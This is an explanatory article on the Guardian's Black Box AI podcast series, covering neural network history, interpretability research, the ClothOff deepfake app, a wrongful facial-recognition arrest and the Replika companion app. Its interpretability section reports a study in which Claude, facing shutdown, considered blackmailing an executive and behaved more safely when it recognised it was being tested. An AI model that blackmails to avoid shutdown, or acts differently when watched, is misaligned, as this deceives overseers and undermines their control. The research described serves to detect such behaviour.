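# The Guardian's Black Box podcast series on artificial intelligence

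## How the series was made and how it explains machines that learn

*Black Box* is a narrative podcast series about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Guardian, a British newspaper, released between 29 February and 21 March 2024. It has a short prologue and six episodes. Michael Safi, who also hosts the paper's daily news podcast, *Today in Focus*, tells the stories of people whose lives AI systems have changed. They include a man in Detroit whom police arrested because a computer misidentified him, and a husband who turned to a chatbot when his wife had cancer.

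In engineering, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings nobody understands. The title of The Guardian's *Black Box* refers to both the human brain and the machine, and the summary of episode 1 describes a meeting of these "two black boxes".

InPublishing's *Guardian launches new podcast series* credits Safi as reporter, Alex Atack as producer and Joshua Kelly as executive producer. Nicola Alexandrou helped with production, Rudi Zygadlo composed the music and designed the sound, and Max Sanderson supervised the music. Nicole Jackson, the Guardian's head of audio, commissioned the series. The Guardian's previous narrative podcast, *Can I Tell You a Secret?*, had just become a Netflix documentary.

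The trailer came out on 15 February and the prologue two weeks later. New episodes followed every Monday and Thursday, and the series runs a little over four hours. In late August 2024 the Guardian ran it again on *Today in Focus*, a show that by the paper's count had already drawn more than 250 million listens. The table follows the episode list in The Guardian's *Black Box* (2024) and uses the episode numbers from launch. Some podcast apps now count the prologue as episode 1, which moves every later number up by one.

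| Episode | Date (2024) | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prologue | 29 February | The collision | Hannah and Noah, her AI companion (a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner) |
| 1 | 4 March | The connectionists | Geoffrey Hinton and the invention of machines that learn |
| 2 | 7 March | The hunt for ClothOff: the deepfake porn app | The search for the people behind an app that makes fake nude images |
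| 3 | 11 March | Repocalypse now | Eugenia Kuyda and Replika, her AI companion app |
| 4 | 14 March | Bing and I | A husband's conversations with a chatbot, and a system that detects cancer early |
| 5 | 18 March | The white mask | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit |
| 6 | 21 March | Shut it down? | Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about the dangers of AI |

Safi told InPublishing that the team began by looking at the effects intelligent machines were already having, but kept being drawn to the people living with them. They came to see their subject as "what it means to be human" at a time when machines can comfort people, cure diseases and fight wars. For Jackson, the question was what giving AI more and more power will mean for everyone's lives.

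The makers called all this a "collision". The word is the title of the prologue, and it appears in the headline of a trade press announcement, Podcasting Today's *The Guardian launches podcast exploring collision between AI and us*. The trailer introduces the idea through three examples: a young woman in Norway whose boyfriend forgets her overnight, the arrested man in Detroit, and a Spanish town where fake pictures of girls are circulating. The word fits some of these cases better than others, because a collision is an accident and somebody chose to make the pictures in Spain.

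### Episode 1: Geoffrey Hinton and the connectionists

Episode 1 explains where AI came from, before the stories about its effects begin. Safi opens by saying that "we're the last generation who's going to remember life before machines could learn", as Fiona McCann reports in The Irish Times' *Black Box* (2024). The episode then turns to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who pioneered neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples instead of following written rules. It continues to 2016, when a machine first beat a leading human player at the board game Go. The credited experts are Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

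Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and then spent a year as a carpenter, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*. In 1972 he started a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. Nearly everyone there worked on symbolic AI, he recalled in an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024). In that approach, programmers write down facts and rules as symbols, and the computer reasons over them. Hinton wanted to build networks that learned by changing the strength of the connections between their units, an approach known as connectionism, which explains the episode's title. The two camps were rivals, and "AI" then meant the symbolic kind. When neural networks began to work, Hinton tried and failed to stop people calling them AI.

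Hinton's supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks but gave them up at about the time Hinton arrived. Hinton said most of their meetings were shouting matches. He kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he could not get his networks working within six months, and then kept needing another six. He says he was lucky he didn't tell Longuet-Higgins that it would take 50 years.

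The sceptics could point to a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot do some very simple things, such as tell whether two inputs are the same. Hinton answered that the proof covered only the simplest networks. It left open whether networks with more layers could do better, and whether someone could find a way to train them. But in 1972 nobody knew how to train them, and doing so would have been hard on the computers of the time anyway. About 40 researchers at Edinburgh shared one with 64 kilobytes of memory. Many people also assumed that a deeper network would get stuck on a mediocre solution, and Hinton complains that they believed this for years without checking.

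Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate in 1978, when there were almost no AI jobs in Britain, and worked in Sussex, San Diego, Cambridge and Pittsburgh before settling in Toronto. In the 1980s he helped to introduce backpropagation, the method researchers had lacked for training networks with several layers, but wide success took much longer. In 2009 two of his students showed that neural networks were slightly better than existing technology at the first stage of speech recognition. In 2012 two others, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition network with his help, now known as AlexNet, and researchers switched to neural networks in large numbers.

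Hinton worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, according to his University of Toronto biography. He said he left because of his age, and he used the occasion to warn that AI might threaten humanity's survival. In October 2024, seven months after the episode came out, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### How a network learns

The units in a neural network hold values and influence one another through connections that training strengthens or weakens, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. A network with only one weight is enough to show how training changes it.

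Suppose this network multiplies its input by its weight. The input is 2, the weight starts at 0.5, and the right answer, or target, is 3.

1. The network computes its output: 2 × 0.5 = 1.
2. The training program measures the error. The output is 2 too low, and squaring the difference gives 4. Squaring makes every error positive and makes large errors count for much more than small ones.
3. The program works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (output − target) × input, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight will lower the error.
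4. The program moves the weight against the gradient by a small fraction of its size. This fraction is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

The output is now 2.6 and the squared error has fallen from 4 to 0.16. A second round brings the weight to 1.46 and the squared error to 0.0064. Further rounds bring the weight closer to 1.5, which gives an output of exactly 3, without a programmer typing that value in. In this example, if the learning rate were above 0.25, each step would overshoot the target by more than the previous error, and the network would get steadily worse.

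With a second weight, the first result passes through another connection before it becomes the output. If the second weight starts at 1, the output is still 1 and the error is still 2. Both weights contributed to that error, so the program has to calculate how much to change each one. Backpropagation does this by starting at the output and working backwards, multiplying by each weight it passes. The gradient is −4 for the second weight and −8 for the first. The same method works for a network with many layers, which is why it answered the old objection to neural networks. It finds pretty good solutions but does not guarantee the best possible one, and Hinton concedes that nobody ever found a method that does.

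The network with two weights also helps show why trained networks are so hard to interpret. Any two weights whose product is 1.5 will solve the problem, such as 1.5 and 1, 0.5 and 3, or 30 and 0.05. A weight of 0.5 therefore has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the other weight. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights that depend on one another in this way. Engineers can print out every weight, but it is hard to explain what they do together.

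Looking at the units instead of the weights helps less than one might hope. From the early 1980s Hinton argued for representing a word as a pattern of activity spread across many units. Large language models do something like this, and a single unit is part of the patterns for many unrelated concepts, which makes units hard to interpret one at a time, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains. People design the training procedure but don't specify what the model learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

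### What researchers can see inside a model

In its summary of episode 1, the Guardian wrote that even the inventors of AI "don't truly understand how it works", which is still true at the end of 2026. It went further in its description of the whole series, calling AI a technology "so complex that its own creators have no idea what it is thinking". That was already an exaggeration in 2024 and is even less accurate now.

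Ten years before the series, researchers had looked inside image-recognition networks and found early layers that detected edges and deeper layers that responded to more complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount. Language models were much harder to interpret. The main advance with language models has been to look for "features" rather than study single units. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to one concept a person can recognise. Researchers can then trace how one feature activates another as the model produces an answer.

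Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published several such traces in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Its researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, and these led to Austin. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than only seeing the features become active, because it shows that the model was using the intermediate step.

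Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that every new way of displaying what happens inside a network had proved his beliefs about it wrong. Anthropic's researchers were also wrong about how Claude writes rhyming poetry. They found the concept "rabbit" active before a line began, as a rhyme for "grab it", though they had expected to show that Claude writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed that concept, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit".

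A model's explanation of how it works can be wrong, so researchers need to examine the network itself. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another computes the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The traces also captured only a fraction of the computation, even for a short prompt, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a few dozen words. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that the method works only for some types of prompt, because not all features are interpretable.

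Two methods from 2026 need less human labour. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model turns the numbers inside the original into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the explanation alone. The closer the match, the better the explanation must have been. To test the method, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and set an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it. This is progress, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers had planted the motive to be found. The explanations also sometimes include invented details.

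The other method picks out words that a model is working with but has not written. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this small set of words to the part of human brain activity that people can describe and control. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* describes a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared inside the model before it had written anything. So did "fake" and "fictional", a sign that it had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed that recognition, blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, which showed that the model's behaviour alone had made it look safer than it was.

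The tool can only name concepts that fit in a single word, and Anthropic warns that it will not catch every scheme. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at Goodfire, a company that does similar research, called it "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp".

The methods that trace features have a deeper problem. Many of them study a simpler stand-in trained to imitate the original network, and two networks can reach the same answers through different internal steps. Barez and colleagues point out that the original may contain signs of deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

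## The episodes on fake nude images and a wrongful arrest

Episodes 2 and 5 are about people who were harmed by AI but had never used it. Classmates made fake nude pictures of the girls in episode 2, and police arrested the man in episode 5 after a computer search he knew nothing about.

### Episode 2: the hunt for ClothOff

In September 2023 a gynaecologist in Almendralejo, a small town in southern Spain, learned from her 14-year-old daughter that someone had used a photograph of the girl to make a fake nude image. It was a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated fake of a real person. Rodriguez Martinez and Rosado's *The Almendralejo case* (2023) describes how the mother made the case public in a live Instagram broadcast. By then schoolchildren had been sharing dozens of such pictures in a WhatsApp group for weeks. Some of the girls had panic attacks or refused to go to school, and some faced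 blackmail.

A very similar case came to light at Westfield High School in New Jersey. The Guardian's reporters connected both cases to ClothOff, a nudification app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Its website was drawing more than 4 million visits a month. After six months of work, the reporters published their findings in Safi, Atack and Kelly's *Revealed* (2024), and the episode followed a week later.

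ClothOff's operators worked hard to stay hidden. They answered journalists' questions in digitally distorted voices. They also presented a chief executive who seems never to have existed. The Guardian judged his portrait "very likely AI-generated", according to BOOM's *Deepfake Watch 5*. Payments went through other businesses, including Texture Oasis, a company registered in London that claimed to sell products for architectural and industrial design. Someone had copied its website text and staff list from a legitimate firm, and one of the supposed employees told the Guardian by phone that he had never heard of the company.

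The operators replied to the podcast in anonymised voice notes. According to Newstex's *Guardian shows how AI already reshapes private lives*, they said that the app was meant to make people less embarrassed about nudity, and that blaming its makers for abuse would be like blaming Gmail for a phishing email. The comparison is poor because ClothOff invited users to "undress anyone", which plainly includes people who have not agreed to it, whereas Gmail doesn't advertise phishing. A spokesperson also told the Guardian that the app could not process images of under-18s, but did not explain how it prevented this or how the pictures in Spain had been made. The spokesperson suggested that a competitor might have made the New Jersey pictures.

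### What the reporters established and what they only suggested

Several small clues led the reporters to Belarus. ClothOff told job applicants to write to an email address at another website, whose owner had hidden his name. An almost identical website was registered openly to a 30-year-old man, and the same username and password worked on both. The reporters also saw chats in which ClothOff's staff called one of them the "founder". That person's Telegram account and an account in the name of the man from the website both showed a hotel in Macau on 24 January 2024 and one in Hong Kong two days later. The Guardian concluded that the accounts belonged either to one person or to two people who had travelled at the same time. The man denied any connection to the app and hung up. An account in the name of a woman in Minsk, apparently his sister, had dealt with banks and business partners for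 ClothOff.

In Russia, the trail led to GGSel, an online marketplace for video games that its chief executive described as a way for Russian gamers to get round sanctions. For a short time, GGSel and ClothOff both listed the same London company, GG Technology Ltd, on their websites. Someone whose LinkedIn profile gave GGSel as his employer uploaded ClothOff's code to a public site and later deleted it. GGSel denied any involvement but did not explain why its website had named GG Technology as its owner.

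This is good evidence that ClothOff took money through a sham company and that whoever controlled certain accounts was working for it. It is reasonable to infer that the man with the website founded ClothOff, though he disputes this. The reporters did not find out who owns the app or who ends up with the profits. The evidence for a link to Russia is the weakest, because it relies heavily on a shared business address and on LinkedIn profiles, where people can claim any employer.

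Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public records, had published its own inquiry, *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), six days before the Guardian. It treats ClothOff as one of four services in a loose network. The four had near-identical page designs, some of their web addresses redirected to one another, and a single dedicated server hosted 35 addresses for ClothOff and similar services. Bellingcat also found much more than the Guardian about the money. Salespeople were on call around the clock to direct buyers to accounts that seemed to sell something else, such as video-game content or computer repairs. The network used or tried to use more than a dozen payment providers, so it could keep operating if it lost one. Several companies closed accounts after Bellingcat told them how they were being used.

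Both inquiries led to GG Technology and GGSel, but this is weaker corroboration than it might seem, because they relied partly on the same websites and company records. Bellingcat focused on a businessman in Valencia with ties to GGSel, while the Guardian focused on the pair from Belarus. A company name at the bottom of a ClothOff page is weak evidence that the company is involved. In February 2025 the owner of an Estonian firm that ClothOff had listed told Bellingcat that the operators were using its name without permission, and said he had helped the Guardian to identify them. The Guardian's findings about Texture Oasis make his account at least plausible.

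### ClothOff since the episode

On the day the Guardian published its article, access to ClothOff from Britain appeared to have been blocked, either by ClothOff or by someone else, but the site stayed up elsewhere. In July 2024, a youth court in Badajoz, Spain, put 15 schoolchildren on probation for a year for making fake nude images, long before anyone who had sold them the tool faced court.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites after two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, read about the problem. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, and that 11 of the original websites had shut down, at least in California. Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more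 defendants, which courts give when defendants don't turn up. One of these is Itai Tech, a company that Bellingcat had found named on two of the network's other services and on old copies of ClothOff's pages.

In 2025 a whistleblower gave documents about ClothOff to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. The documents put its annual budget at about $3.5 million, according to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*, an Ars Technica article on the leak. They also described a plan to enter the German market using fake nude images of well-known singers, actresses and influencers. This plan is hard to reconcile with the story about helping people feel at ease with nudity.

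A 17-year-old from New Jersey sued ClothOff in October 2025, saying that a classmate had used it on a photograph of her in 2023. Her complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and the two people from the Guardian's investigation. According to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, it also alleges that several other nudification services run on ClothOff's software. If that is true, closing ClothOff would do more good than its own traffic suggests. She had already sued a classmate, but people involved in cases like that can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. The difficulty in the new case is finding the defendants and serving them with papers. ClothOff responded that making such images of children with its service is "technically impossible", which is close to what it had told the Guardian.

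ClothOff survived all this for at least a while. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted 1.98 million visits to its main website in October 2025, more than double the monthly average from the previous winter and spring. After the New Jersey suit began, TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* reported that the app was no longer in the two main app stores but still worked on the web and through Telegram. It probably still operates in December 2026, since its operators remain out of reach, but the traffic figures are now a year old.

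### Laws on nudification apps

For a long time, the law covered fake nude images but not the tools used to make them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). None of these measures stops companies from selling apps that make such images.

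Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself. General-purpose chatbots can now make fake nudes too, a problem for the law that barely existed when the episode came out. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make thousands of sexualised pictures of women within a few days, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*. Grok's maker, xAI, sued to block the Minnesota law as a violation of free speech. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is critical of xAI but argues that its case has merit. In Masnick and Moody's *nudification* (2026), a collection of Techdirt posts, Mike Masnick points out that the law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and that the ban applies even if the person in the picture consented. A judge ruled against xAI in September,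 partly because it had waited almost three months to sue, which leaves the free speech argument unsettled.

The European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban comes from an amendment to the AI Act and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is too early to tell whether it works. A company in the British Virgin Islands may well ignore it, so its effect will depend largely on the businesses that help such services reach customers.

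*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harms, counted 181 websites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. Two of the 163 sites that opened from Britain checked that users were adults. Just over half the traffic to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to them, and a quarter came from search engines. Display advertising brought in less than 3%, though some of the people who typed in the address may have first seen it in an advert. San Francisco has moved on to the app stores, and in July 2026 it sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026).

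### Episode 5: the arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a thief took five watches, worth $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. On 9 January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, though he had nothing to do with it. They handcuffed him on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched. He describes the arrest in National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence*.

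Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) reconstructed what had happened. A security contractor for the shop reviewed the surveillance video and sent a copy to the police. Five months after the theft, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video through a facial recognition search, which compares one face with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. The database held 49 million photographs, and the results included an old driving licence picture of Williams.

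The examiner could have stopped there, because the still was a poor image of a man in a cap. Instead, the result went to Detroit with a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The detectives could then have looked for evidence that Williams had been in the shop, such as phone location records or clothes like the thief's. They would have struggled to find any, since he had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft.

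The police put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to the security contractor. She had never seen the thief in person, only on the same video, but she picked Williams. She could have declined to choose, and the officials who approved the warrant could have asked whether she had been there. The police could also have corrected the mistake soon after the arrest, when Williams held the still next to his face in the interview room and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. They still kept him in custody for about 30 hours in all. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

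The software made one mistake, and at least four people failed to catch it. Each could assume that someone else had checked it or that the computer was probably right.

### Why a search hit is weak evidence

A search can have a very low error rate and still produce mostly wrong answers. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in 100,000 comparisons, and police search 10 million photographs. The expected number of wrong matches is

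10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

If the thief is in the database and the search finds him, one of the 101 matches is right, so each match, taken alone, has about a 1% chance of being him. If he isn't in the database, every match is wrong. A search of 49 million photographs at the same error rate would give about 490 wrong matches.

Police can set a stricter threshold. At one error in 10 million comparisons, the search would produce about one wrong match, but it would also miss the right person more often. Many systems don't rely on a threshold and list the nearest faces instead, so every search returns a top candidate.

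Other evidence can strengthen a weak match. Suppose phone records place a suspect near the shop, and only one innocent person in 1,000 would have been there at the time. Of the 100 wrong matches, an expected 0.1 would pass this test. If the thief is in the database and also passes, a person who passes is the thief about 91% of the time (1 ÷ 1.1). This works because being near the shop has nothing to do with what someone looks like. A witness who identifies the suspect in a line-up adds much less than she appears to, because the software has already picked out people who resemble the thief. The Detroit line-up added almost nothing, because the witness was comparing Williams with the same video.

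### The white mask and racial differences in error

The episode's title almost certainly refers to the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she built a mirror to project an animal or a hero onto her face. Buolamwini, who is Black, recalls in the Ford Foundation's *Fighting the "coded gaze"* that the software had trouble detecting her face but detected her at once when she put on a white mask.

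Buolamwini then tested commercial systems with Timnit Gebru in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and used products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The highest error rate of any product was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Even the most accurate product misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women.

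*Gender Shades* tested products that guess people's sex, though Science Friday described it, as many do, as finding that facial recognition is most accurate for white men. The police search in Detroit was trying to identify someone, and a system could be bad at one task and good at the other. *Gender Shades* showed that companies were selling products with very large differences in accuracy between groups, which they had either not noticed or not fixed. It didn't measure how often a police search picks the wrong person.

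The better evidence for that comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that tests facial recognition software. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In database searches, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. But the differences varied widely between products, and some of the most accurate showed hardly any. NIST has continued to test new algorithms and publish their error rates by group, so a police force can check a product before buying it.

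Differences of this size matter a lot in a large search. If the false-match rate for one group is ten times the rate for everyone else, a million photographs of that group will produce as many wrong matches as ten million photographs of other people.

### The settlement and the argument over police use

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, three months after the episode, and paid him $300,000. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, published the settlement's new rules on facial recognition. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a search result alone, or on a search result followed by a line-up. Before they put someone in a line-up, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The police also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and to review every case since 2017 in which they used it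 to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These rules address what went wrong, and Detroit had good reason to understand the problem by 2024. In 2023 its police had wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and had contractions in a holding cell, as Buolamwini describes in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023). The settlement does not bind other police forces. In New Jersey, a receipt showing where he had been helped Nijeer Parks clear himself of a false charge, and he worried in WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* that the next person might not have one. A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 counted at least eight wrongful arrests across the country. In August 2025 the New York Times reported another, of a man about eight inches taller than the person the victim had described. New York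 police had put him in a photo line-up after a facial recognition search, and the victim had picked him out.

Police argue that facial recognition gives detectives somewhere to start when they have a face but no name. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that his detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. The software has also improved. In NIST's tests on good-quality photographs, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Supporters add that witnesses make mistakes too, and that a search can clear a suspect as well as find one.

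Critics reply that an arrest is not proof of guilt, and that O'Neill's figures don't include how many of the 998 were the wrong person. Tests on clear photographs are also weak evidence of how well the software handles a blurred still from a shop camera. Police chiefs usually answer that a person always checks the result. James Craig, who ran Detroit's force when Williams's case became public, said that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He was arguing, rightly, for careful detective work. But the Washington Post found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence against them.

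## The episodes on AI companions, comfort in illness and cancer detection

Unlike Robert Williams and the girls in Almendralejo, the people in the prologue and in episodes 3 and 4 chose to use AI. It helped most of them, at least for a while.

### The prologue: Hannah and Noah

Hannah (not her real name) was socially isolated when she started talking to Noah, her AI companion. According to Newstex, Noah was charming and attentive and eventually proposed a relationship, and Hannah felt as loved and respected as she might have with a human partner. The Guardian writes in its summary that Noah has changed her life for the better but that she has concerns about him, without giving the reasons.

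Episode 3 gives one good reason to worry about any AI companion: the company that owns it can change it. The young woman in the trailer, whose boyfriend in rural Norway "forgets who she is overnight", is probably from this episode, because users of the companion app Replika described something similar in early 2023. But the Guardian's summaries don't place her in any episode, and she could also be Hannah.

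### Episode 3: Eugenia Kuyda and Replika

Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist, moved from Moscow to San Francisco in 2015 with her best friend, Roman. They shared a flat and often texted each other from adjoining rooms. Then a car hit and killed Roman. In Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, Kuyda recalled that he had left little behind except his messages, which she kept rereading. She was already working on conversational software, so she used the messages to build a chatbot that wrote like him.

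Talking to the chatbot helped her grieve. She was more surprised that people who had never met Roman confided in it, and she concluded that many of them badly needed someone to listen.

Replika came out in 2017 with crude technology, relying partly on scripts and on programs that picked the best reply from a stock of existing ones. Kuyda thought a bot that couldn't talk well might still be able to listen. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*, she said that a 19-year-old in Texas emailed the day after the launch to say that a conversation with her Replika had stopped her from taking her own life. By late 2024 more than 30 million people had signed up. They typically talked to their companions a couple of times a day, with one long session before going to sleep.

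Kuyda had expected users to treat Replika as a friend or a kind of journal, and says it never occurred to her that they would fall in love with it. She now thinks that was hard to prevent with something so accepting. The episode's expert on the subject is Kate Devlin of King's College London, who has written a book about sex and robots, according to The Guardian's *Repocalypse now*.

One user, a man named Butterworth, designed a companion with pink hair and a face tattoo. Over three years their friendship became romantic and then sexual, and they "married" in the app. In early February 2023 the companion began to turn him down. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that Replika had removed erotic roleplay and that its chatbots now answered sexual messages by suggesting something else.

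The company gave no warning. Users complained online for about a week before a Facebook group's administrator reported that the company had confirmed the change, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*. Some paying customers got refunds. In late March, Kuyda let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that users often said their Replika had changed after the update, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

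The update took away some users' pornography, but other users had complained before it that their chatbots were sending them sexual messages they didn't want. Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that the company had to do its safety work very fast because language models were improving so quickly, and that some of the changes were "maybe a little bit too robust". She spoke by phone to hundreds of upset users. The company had a good reason to change the app, but it should have told users.

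### How an update changes a companion overnight

An AI companion is usually several pieces of software running on a company's servers, though it seems like one individual. A language model writes the replies, and hidden instructions set the character it plays. The model's weights normally contain nothing about a particular user, so a memory system searches earlier conversations for anything relevant and adds it to the model's input. Filters may then block or replace the reply. The app on the user's phone mainly displays the result.

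Suppose a user writes that she saw her sister today. The memory system finds a note that the sister is getting married in June, and the companion asks about the wedding.

If the company swaps the language model, the note is still there, but the companion asks the question in an unfamiliar style. If the company makes the filter stricter, the companion can still chat about the wedding but responds coldly when the conversation becomes romantic. If the memory search fails, the companion may ask whether she has a sister. The user can't tell which part has changed. The company can make the change for everyone at once, which is why so many people had the same experience in the same week.

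Memory is difficult for an AI companion even when nothing has changed. Kuyda said that searching stored text works well when someone asks a question, because the system can use the question to find what is relevant. In ordinary conversation, though, a good friend brings up the right thing without being asked. A companion that mentioned a headache from six months ago would seem odd or intrusive, as if it were spying.

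Improvements can also upset users. People are pleased when an assistant such as ChatGPT gets smarter, but Kuyda said that if she woke up to a husband five times smarter, she would want her regular husband back. Replika therefore introduced a version history, which lets users return to an older model. This only works while the company keeps the old models running, which may include some whose behaviour it had wanted to fix.

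### Italy's fine and Kuyda's promises

On 2 February 2023, just before users noticed the change, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority said an app that intervenes in people's moods could increase the risks for those still growing up or emotionally fragile, according to Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. Given the timing, the order may have contributed to the end of erotic roleplay, but Kuyda's account of the update doesn't mention Italy.

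The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that, until the day of the order, the company had identified no legal basis for processing the data and had no way of checking users' ages, although it said minors were not allowed. Its later age checks were still deficient. The European Data Protection Board published these findings in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. The fine was less than three months' revenue at Replika's early 2023 rate of about $2 million a month. Luka challenged the decision in court, and the authority opened a second inquiry into how the company trains its model, according to the Garante Privacy notice of the fine.

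In July 2026 the same authority fined the maker of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the authority had again found problems with age checks and the protection of minors.

Kuyda agrees that children should not use AI companions until people know more about the effects. She thinks companions would be dangerous if designed to hold people's attention, since the relationships people can't stop thinking about are often unhealthy. She would rather measure "human flourishing", which includes friendships, health and a sense of purpose. Her ideal companion would notice that someone hadn't spoken to a friend for months and suggest writing to them. She doubts that governments can regulate this technology, because it changes too fast, and puts more faith in public awareness and the good intentions of founders.

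Good intentions may not be enough. When Kuyda's interviewer, Rana el Kaliouby, tried Replika in late 2024, she asked for a friend like Nancy Drew, the girl detective. The app gave her a blonde avatar in a red bathing suit, which soon sent a voice message about how intimate it all felt. Kuyda replied that new avatars were on the way. She also argues that charging subscriptions keeps the company honest, because users are its customers rather than a product sold to advertisers. Subscriptions remove the pressure to sell adverts, but the company still loses revenue when a lonely user makes friends and cancels.

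In early 2024 Replika's main measure of success was the share of conversations that made people feel better. This is more humane than counting the minutes people spend talking to it, but it is a poor measure of flourishing, because a companion could cheer someone up every evening for a year while that person stopped seeing anyone else.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

The best-known study of Replika is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), by Maples and colleagues at Stanford. They surveyed about 1,000 student users in late 2021. About half reported benefits such as less anxiety or a feeling of support. Among those who said their social lives had changed, three times as many became more sociable as became less so. About 3% said Replika had helped stop their suicidal thoughts.

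Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, estimated from this that the app might cut suicidal thoughts by about a quarter. He took the 7% of young adults who report such thoughts, doubled it for Replika users, and compared the 3% with the resulting 14%, though 3% is closer to a fifth of 14%. His calculation assumes that none of these students would have improved without the app. The survey had no comparison group to test this, and it probably missed people who quit Replika because it made them feel worse. Even so, thirty people's reports that the app helped them at such a time deserve to be taken seriously.

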